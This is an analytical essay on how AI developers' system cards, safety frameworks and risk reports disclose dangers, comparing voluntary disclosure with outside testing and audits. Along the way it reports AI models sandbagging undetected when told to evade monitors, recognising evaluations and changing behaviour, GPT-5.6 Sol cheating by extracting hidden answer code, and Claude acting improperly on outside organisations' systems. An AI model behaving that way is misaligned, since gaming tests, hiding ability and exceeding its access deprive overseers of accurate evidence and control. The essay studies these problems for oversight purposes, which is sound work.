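# Adversarial elicitation and voluntary disclosure in AI companies' safety reporting

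## What safety reporting consists of and how its reliability can be judged

Companies that build advanced AI models publish accounts of what those models can do, what harm they might cause and what the company has done about it. Voluntary disclosure means that a company chooses to publish this information and does so in its own words. Outsiders can get the same information by testing the models, questioning the company or using legal powers. When they are looking for what the company has not said, this is called adversarial elicitation. The dangers include models that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-protected computer networks or act against the intentions of the people running them.

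It is hard to tell which practice reveals more of these dangers, because a company's staff know things about their models that no outsider does, but outsiders have less reason to withhold bad news.

### The documents

Most readers first encounter safety reporting through the system card, a report that the developer writes and publishes along with a new model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before release. These cards have grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), health advice, invented facts, deception of users and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also describes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is a government body, and the research group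 Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three categories for dangerous capabilities in the narrow sense: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. System cards are public, and customers, researchers and regulators all read them.

A developer sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous in a separate document, its frontier safety framework. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of the policy's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

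Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and assesses risks at AI companies. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by March 2025 METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Companies make and revise these commitments themselves. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Since version 3.0, it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

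Companies publish system cards when they release products, so the cards can miss a model that a company uses for its own research but never sells. To address this, Anthropic publishes a third kind of document, the risk report, every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a new model. The report includes an unreleased model if Anthropic judges that the model could pose significantly more risk of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic reaches that judgment between reports, it allows itself 30 days to publish a separate analysis. Risk reports share much of their content with system cards, but in them Anthropic also uses the test results to argue how much risk there is overall and whether the benefits justify it.

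Specialists at Anthropic draft the company's risk report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then share it with the board and a separate oversight trust. At least 200 employees get the full text. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. The company tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is 186 pages long.

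### How a two-page form became the public record

The system card developed from a much simpler document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to every model they release, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They worried that a system could work well on average but badly for particular groups of people, and that buyers would not learn this from its documentation. The card would therefore state the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its error rates by sex, age, skin type and combinations of these. They filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that flags toxic comments.

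The template has sections for ethical considerations and caveats but none for what a malicious person could do with the model. According to *EvalCards* (2025), it still has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. The move from "model" to "system" came partly from Meta. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recounts Meta's argument that documenting the model alone is not enough because risk arises in the whole product, including its data and software. Companies then adopted frameworks in which they promised to test for severe risks, and the document they already published with each model was the obvious place to report the results.

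The developer still decides what to put in the card, as in the original. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the section on a model's details should not force anyone to "compromise private information". That concession was sensible for a model that detects smiles, but it matters more when the card is the main public evidence on whether a model can help make a weapon.

### Two meanings of elicitation

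Researchers elicit a model's capabilities by trying prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training until it shows the most it can do. In the 2024 edition of its survey of companies' frameworks, METR found that companies intend their evaluations to draw out a model's full capabilities. Investigators and regulators, by contrast, elicit information from a company, such as test results, incident logs or the reasoning behind a release.

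The distinction applies to outside testers, who may need information from the company, access to the model, or both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members are AI developers, separates checking the developer's work from testing the model with the assessor's own methods. An assessor who reviews a company's methodology needs its test designs and scoring rules to judge, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. An assessor who attacks the model's safeguards with their own techniques needs access to the model. Replication requires both, because the assessor must rerun the developer's exact prompts.

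METR has done both kinds of work on Anthropic. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model cites the findings as consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research remains low. Some weeks later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed one of the company's safety arguments using only the internal version of the August report.

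Testers who can use a model but can't see the company's documents may spend weeks rediscovering what the company already knows, or never find it. Reviewers who see only the documents base their conclusions on the company's tests, so any flaws in those tests carry over. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methodology cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test.

### From voluntary to compelled

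Voluntary disclosure can include unwelcome news. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was the company's first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. It added that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) than its predecessor was. OpenAI disclosed both facts without outsiders having to extract them. It also chose how to frame them, and placed the news about monitoring beside the statement that the new model was better aligned.

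The next category is invited assessment, in which the company gives an outsider access and helps set the terms. In the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that none of their conclusions changed during the company's check. Whether such a review counts as adversarial depends on how much weight one gives to the unused veto.

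Outsiders can test a product without the company's permission if they have access to it. Mitchell and colleagues recount an early case in which Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The systems' documentation, where there was any, had given buyers very little information. Outsiders cannot use this method to test AI systems inside a company without its cooperation. To assess AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR needed all four companies to take part.

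A law, subpoena or court order can compel a company to disclose information it has not volunteered. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, is one example. Where such a law sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, Anthropic addresses the requirements in a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. But a law compels disclosure only on the subjects lawmakers thought to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) compared the risks that company policies and legal texts cover, and found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the European Union's code of practice covers in part.

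These practices can overlap. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 under both its voluntary policy and its compliance framework and described the work in one system card, so a single document may contain both voluntary and legally required disclosures.

### A measure of reliability

Before the public, or anyone else outside the company, learns of a danger, three things have to happen. Someone has to test for it, the test has to find it, and whoever found it has to report it. The chance that the danger surfaces is the product of the three:

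S = T × F × R

T is the chance that someone tests for the danger, F is the chance that such a test finds it, and R is the chance that the finder reports it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company tests for 90% of the dangers in its models, finds 70% of those, and reports half of what it finds. Then S is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. An outside tester who covers only 40% of the dangers, finds 60% of those, and reports 95% of the findings has an S of about 23%, lower than the company's despite being far more candid. If the outsider matched the company's coverage, its S would rise to 51%, and if the company reported 90% of its findings, its S would rise to 57%. Because the factors are multiplied, improving the lowest one offers the largest potential gain.

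T depends largely on the framework, since testers look for what it lists. Brundage and colleagues judge that company policies cover information security fully but cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms only in part. F depends on effort and access, and most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. It also depends on the model. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag (deliberately underperform on evaluations) without being detected. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, more often than the company believes.

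R is the hardest factor for outsiders to observe. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively, and that developers have an interest in favourable results. A rule that raises R may also lower T, because a company that expects to have to publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard.

R also depends on who receives the report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted improperly on other organisations' systems, including some US government agency websites. It does not identify the organisations, and it gives less detail than the company would otherwise have given. The White House received a briefing, and each agency received a notice. An assessor under contract may see more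 than either, but may have to keep part of it confidential. A finding can therefore have an R near one for a regulator or an assessor and near zero for the public, so a claim that some practice "surfaces" dangers means little unless it specifies who learns of them.

If the company's and the outsider's blind spots are unrelated, the invented numbers above give a chance of 1 − (0.68 × 0.77), or about 48%, that at least one of them surfaces a given danger. The chance will be lower if the outsider works from the company's own documents, because the outsider will then tend to miss what the company missed.

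None of these quantities has a known value, and S may never have one, because calculating it would require counting all the dangers, including those that nobody found. For example, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were not running on a large body of exchanges with contractors. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Anyone who scored Anthropic's record that spring from its published failures would presumably have scored it too high, and nobody can tell which lapses a score would miss today.

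Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting some, marking them, putting them back, and netting again. They calculate the total from the share of marked fish in the second catch, which works only if marked fish are no more likely to be caught than unmarked ones. Applied to AI, this method would underestimate the dangers that both a company and outside assessors had missed. Assessors often start from the company's papers, so they are much more likely to find dangers the company has already found, which would inflate the overlap between the two sets of findings.

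In the remaining cases, a company and an outsider have each given an account of the same facts. If one account omits something that the other includes, one can ask whether its author did not look for it, looked but did not find it, or found it but did not report it. These cases are not a random sample. They arise mostly where something had already gone wrong in public or where a company had agreed to give an outsider access, so they are better evidence about R, and sometimes about F, than about the dangers for which nobody tested.

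## How much of what system cards claim can be checked

An outsider can check a claim in a system card if the developer has published enough information to rerun the test or follow the reasoning. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether an outsider could validate each claim from the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable.

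Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field rubric designed to show whether another person could reproduce the result. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, or a lack of access to whatever the company had tested. Suppose a card says that a model "rarely" helps with dangerous requests. Nobody can test that claim until the company puts a number on "rarely". If the number is 2%, a reader still needs to know how many times the testers tried each request and what tools the model had. And if the requests are secret, or the company tested a version it never released, even a perfect description won't let anyone repeat the test. A company can easily clarify its wording and add a few pages on procedure, but it may have good reasons to refuse access.

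Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the claims were drawn at random, the true share of verifiable claims could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

A larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026), also found safety claims poorly supported. Mahule used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These figures don't replicate Chaudhury's, because the documents are different and a claim can be well supported even if no one can rerun the test.

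In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found cards for 498, of which 376 had fields specifically about safety. But many of the safety sections consist of disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure or account of when the safeguards fail. Such a warning can't be checked, because no result could prove it wrong. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

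### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed audit, though it covers only one kind of test. It compares the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. STREAM's 28 criteria cover the threat that a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the scores, the human performance used for comparison, and how the company interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives (one set for human graders, another for automatic ones), so at most 23 apply to any one test.

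For most tests, two of the three authors independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the marks to the companies for comment. The best-reported test in the o3 card at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The corresponding figures were 11 of 23 for the Claude card and 5 of 19 for the Gemini card.

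The companies could do much better by copying each other. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were satisfied at least partially by one or more cards, including eight that were satisfied fully by at least one. No card satisfied the other seven, even partially. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the cards, no full account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and no statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

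The lack of detail about elicitation matters most for judging how dangerous a model is. A model may score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the testers tried.

Some of the missing information was already public. In the Gemini card, Google compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and plausibly about the same on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because their virology score came from a harder version of the test than the one Gemini took. Still, readers judging whether the model might help someone make a weapon need to know how it compares with experts, not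 just that it improved on earlier models.

McCaslin and Righetti graded the companies against STREAM, a standard they had helped write. They chose three cards that were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Comparing companies

Meta's record supports that impression. July 2025 tables from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, show one page on frontier risks in Meta's Llama 4 card, with no numerical results. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) drew on more than 50 pages of Meta's report on its newer model, Muse Spark.

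The 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and automated AI research, along with some of their elicitation methods. xAI, which develops the Grok models, reports less than these four and reports nothing on automated AI research. The institute found no such tests in the documents for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. It found a hacking score for the Chinese company Z.ai, but the company had not presented it as part of any risk assessment.

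None of the nine companies in the index had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with the model's help, and another group attempts it without. The difference between their results measures how much the model helped. Anthropic had run trials on an earlier model, and researchers outside Google had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

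The second gap is independent review. The institute found no outside experts who had verified a company's own dangerous-capability tests and judged its interpretation of them. Several cards include results from outside testers, but those testers examined the model, not the company's evaluations of it. Even then, most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, according to Staufer and colleagues.

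These tables are more useful here than the index's letter grades. A panel of seven experts awards the grades without fixed weights, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful, so the tables record what companies say they did. The tables can also be imprecise. The institute's November 2025 table lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as including human baselines for its biological tests, but Reed and colleagues could not find them.

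*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Google lost six and Anthropic five.

Only part of the fall reflects growing secrecy. The researchers had also rewritten many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which scored 14. They did find some real declines in disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

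Only ten of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks and the measures taken against them. Many of the others cover topics such as training data, water use and who the customers are, so IBM's top score of 95 is weak evidence about how well it tests for dangers. Wan and colleagues found, much as the other audits did, that companies usually publish the results of risk tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

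### One score from the o3 card

The card for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. This skill matters because a novice trying to grow a virus will probably get stuck when a procedure goes wrong. According to Reed and colleagues, the card gives a score of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1.

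To check the score, an outsider would need the questions, the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it received, and the scoring rules. SecureBio keeps the questions private. OpenAI stated the answer format, in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and gave a human score for comparison, but it did not give a margin of error. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.5 describes a 350-question version of the test. On a test of that length, a 59% score would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. Two models with identical scores could therefore differ in ability by several points.

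To check the conclusion that o3 had not improved, a reader would also need to know whether the test could still detect an improvement, and it seems that it could not. SecureBio's recommended version, published after the o3 card, requires a model to identify every correct answer, which is much harder than picking one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may already have been too close to the ceiling for a more capable model to score noticeably higher.

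OpenAI's 59% was presumably accurate, and nothing here suggests that the company misreported it. OpenAI couldn't have explained a departure from a recommendation that nobody had yet published, and in the same card it clearly explained how it had modified another test, ProtocolQA. But the 59% wasn't evidence that o3 had made no progress, and readers of the card couldn't have known that until someone ran the harder version.

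### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block what the training misses. A test of the finished product measures the model's capabilities and its safeguards together. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to, a tester may record a wrong answer, and the score will make the model look less capable than it is.

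In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models' chemistry knowledge separately from their safeguards. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

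OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with fewer than 15%. A reader given only the knowledge scores would have thought o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous, and one given only the compliance rates would not have known that o1 was more knowledgeable than Claude and Gemini.

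A rough calculation shows why both figures matter. Suppose a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless ones whenever it complies. The share of dangerous requests that get a correct answer is then

correct dangerous answers = knowledge × compliance

For GPT-4o this is about 0.72 × 0.5, or 36%. For o1 it is at most 0.72 × 0.15, or about 11%. If someone finds a jailbreak that makes both models comply every time, both figures rise to 72%, and o1 becomes as dangerous as GPT-4o. The result after safeguards describes the risk until they fail, when the result before safeguards applies instead.

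Safeguards sometimes fail even without an attacker. Anthropic left some contractor chats without its bioweapon classifiers, so any test result that depended on those classifiers did not apply to those chats.

Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. The models they studied are now old, and they acknowledge that their thresholds for calling a model risky were arbitrary. Some companies have since become more open. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, which met its condition for release. If Meta had published only the second rating, outsiders could not have known that the release depended on the safeguards working.

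### Cards that came late

People can start using a model before there is a card to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. Journalists asked about the missing card in early April, and Google published a short version in mid-April. By July, the Future of Life Institute was working from a 17-page card, and it noted that Google still called the release a "Preview" and was promising a detailed technical report only once the model became generally available. The version that Reed and colleagues marked is dated 27 June, three months after the public release.

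On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. They also asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Under that definition, a company could not postpone its safety report by calling a release a preview.

The letter can't have prompted the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which had already been public for months. The journalists' questions more likely prompted the April version, because Google had intended to wait for general availability before publishing, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Google later published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refers readers to that report for more detail on the evaluations, so part of the published method describes tests on the previous model.

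xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. The Future of Life Institute had found none for Grok 3 either. Within days, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public. The company's card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It covers biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and persuasion, according to the Future of Life Institute, but has nothing on automated AI research and does not classify the model under a safety framework. Whether the criticism brought the card out or xAI was already preparing it is unclear.

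In both cases, outsiders could easily complain because they could see that a document was missing. A missing margin of error or an incomplete account of elicitation is much harder to campaign about publicly.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have serious reasons for not publishing everything. A good biological weapons test concentrates on the steps where novices fail, so its questions and answers would help someone stuck at one of them. A full account of elicitation would explain how to get the most dangerous help out of the model. Elicitation techniques can also be commercially valuable, since those that make a model better at a dangerous task may make it better at ordinary work.

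Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then answer from memory. On a dangerous-capability test, this contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This is still a problem, because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful as a warning. On a refusal test, a model that has memorised the right refusals looks safer than it is.

Reed and colleagues accept these concerns and suggest ways around them. A company can publish one example question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. It can also show the full elicitation method to an independent expert, who confirms publicly that the testers followed good practice. Under STREAM, an outsider's attestation counts in place of a detail that the company withholds for security reasons. But attestation depends on independent review of the company's tests, which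 the Future of Life Institute could not find at any of the nine companies.

Some tests can be made repeatable without revealing anything dangerous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine learning conference, cites an Anthropic evaluation that used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that later runs would not depend on a changing internet. The proposal also gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a model whose safety claims outsiders still can't reproduce. The model has a public technical report, a risk report and evaluations by two outside bodies, but Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report.

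Much of what Reed and colleagues found missing is not sensitive. Publishing a margin of error, or an expert score that someone else has already published, doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Security, trade secrets and contamination may explain why the questions are private, but they don't explain why these numbers are missing, which seems more likely to be due to haste or habit.

### Unverifiable claims and false ones

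None of these audits set out to test whether companies publish false results, and none shows that they do. Chaudhury's figure of 21% shows how often readers have to take the company's word, and it would be the same whether all of the other claims were true or half of them were false.

A reader has reason to give more weight to a claim that can be checked, even before anybody has checked it. A company that publishes its questions and method risks embarrassment if it has made a mistake, because a competitor or a graduate student can rerun the test. If it publishes only a conclusion, the same mistake can go unnoticed for years, even when everyone involved is honest.

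## GPT-5 and gpt-oss: how testing effort and access change what is found

Testers learn that a model can break into a computer when it does so during a test, but they learn much less when it fails, because it might have succeeded with another try, a better tool or more time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, though readers can easily mistake a low score for an upper bound.

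Luck alone can hide an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 2% of its attempts. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so a tester who stops after ten will probably report that the model can't do the task. Even a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. An attacker can keep trying for much longer and needs only one success.

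In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

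### What raises a score

Most tests stop a model after a fixed amount of work, measured in tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) examines how much that limit matters. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They allowed roughly ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Higher limits raised scores substantially on several sets, including the hacking tasks.

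Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A company that keeps last year's token limit to compare models fairly may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than it did the previous model's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes with the budget, since the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could do and the low end shows what almost anyone could do.

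A larger testing budget doesn't always help much. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss answer each question several times and taking the most common answer didn't improve its score on a multiple-choice biology test.

Test results also depend on the tools a tester uses. A model working on a long task runs inside a scaffold, a program that passes it instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but METR's preliminary estimate with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, was under an hour. The two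 sets of tasks differed slightly, but a tester who had used only Codex would have reported a much weaker model.

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it declined to answer. OpenAI also trained what companies call a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. After further training in biology, that version beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

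The most expensive way to raise a model's score is to train it further on the dangerous task. The result shows what an attacker could get from a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen.

### What outsiders need permission for

Anyone with a customer account can make more attempts, pay for more tokens and write a better scaffold, but removing refusals or retraining the model usually requires the company's help.

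*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the outputs. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole model, including its internal activity, and retrain it. The paper treats information and time separately, because a tester with full access to the model may still not know how the company trained it, or may have only a few days for testing.

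They combine these into three levels. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. They suggest AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a step change, or a case where the release decision depends on the test. Testers with more access should miss fewer dangerous abilities, but they also have more that could leak. A helpful-only model could help with an attack, and the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design.

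Reading a model's chain of thought still counts as black-box access in this scheme. METR had roughly this level of access when it tested GPT-5, along with some answers from OpenAI.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR had spent three weeks evaluating its reasoning model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises four tentative conclusions. METR thought the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model probably could not seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, and probably could not survive on its own by acquiring computers and evading shutdown. METR expected these three conclusions to hold after some further development, such as another step as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

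METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3. The uncertainty range was 65 minutes to four and a half hours, but METR thought even the top of that range was far short of what the dangers would require.

METR also examined why GPT-5 failed some tasks. It found at least seven that GPT-5 never completed and that METR was confident the model lacked the ability to do. Checking the causes of failure makes a low score better evidence of inability. When METR did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that broken or ambiguous tasks had caused some of the failures, and removing seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

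A score doesn't show whether a model failed on purpose, or "sandbagged". To check for this, METR relied on the chain of thought, which OpenAI let it read in some of the tests. METR had another model, based on o4-mini, check 789 runs, and this check found no clear evidence of sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the automated reading also caught many cases of cheating.

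METR's staff read some of GPT-5's reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. They could not have seen this from its answers alone. In one run GPT-5 correctly named the exercise and METR as its author, but in others it guessed the wrong evaluator.

A chain of thought is good evidence only if the company hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. METR couldn't see the training, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. One was that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning.

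METR also needed to know that GPT-5 was unlikely to be much better than existing models at sandbagging and sabotage. OpenAI answered that the capabilities METR had measured were in line with the trend in computing power, and that it had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed. When METR asked whether its results matched what OpenAI knew, OpenAI replied that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting them, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance.

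The conclusion about misleading researchers depended most on these answers. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, 789 clean runs would be very weak evidence. The conclusions about research speed and survival had more margin for error, because the time horizon was far below the danger level. They could have held even if the scaffold was moderately poor, but perhaps not if OpenAI had a private tool that multiplied the model's abilities, and only OpenAI could say whether it did. The forecast that the next step would also be safe depended partly on OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was on trend.

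METR said the checklist made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations. It used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said it was assuming OpenAI's answers were true and had not independently verified them. The answer about elicitation had changed slightly. In August OpenAI said it knew of no techniques that drastically improved performance, and in November it said it had shared any such techniques with METR. Only summaries of the checklist and the answers are public. Lucas Sato of METR said the checklist's specific wording was among the redactions from the GPT-5 report, and that no redaction had affected the conclusions.

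OpenAI gave METR more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the raw chain of thought, a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree", and updated answers to questions about risk. METR (2026) still couldn't get a usable measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

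METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had deeper access than in 2025 but could rely less on its own measurement.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it where the developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Testing the released version with its refusals intact would have measured behavior that an attacker could easily change.

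OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss by acting as an attacker. Wallace and colleagues, all at the company, assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model as good from scratch. They retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own best training methods.

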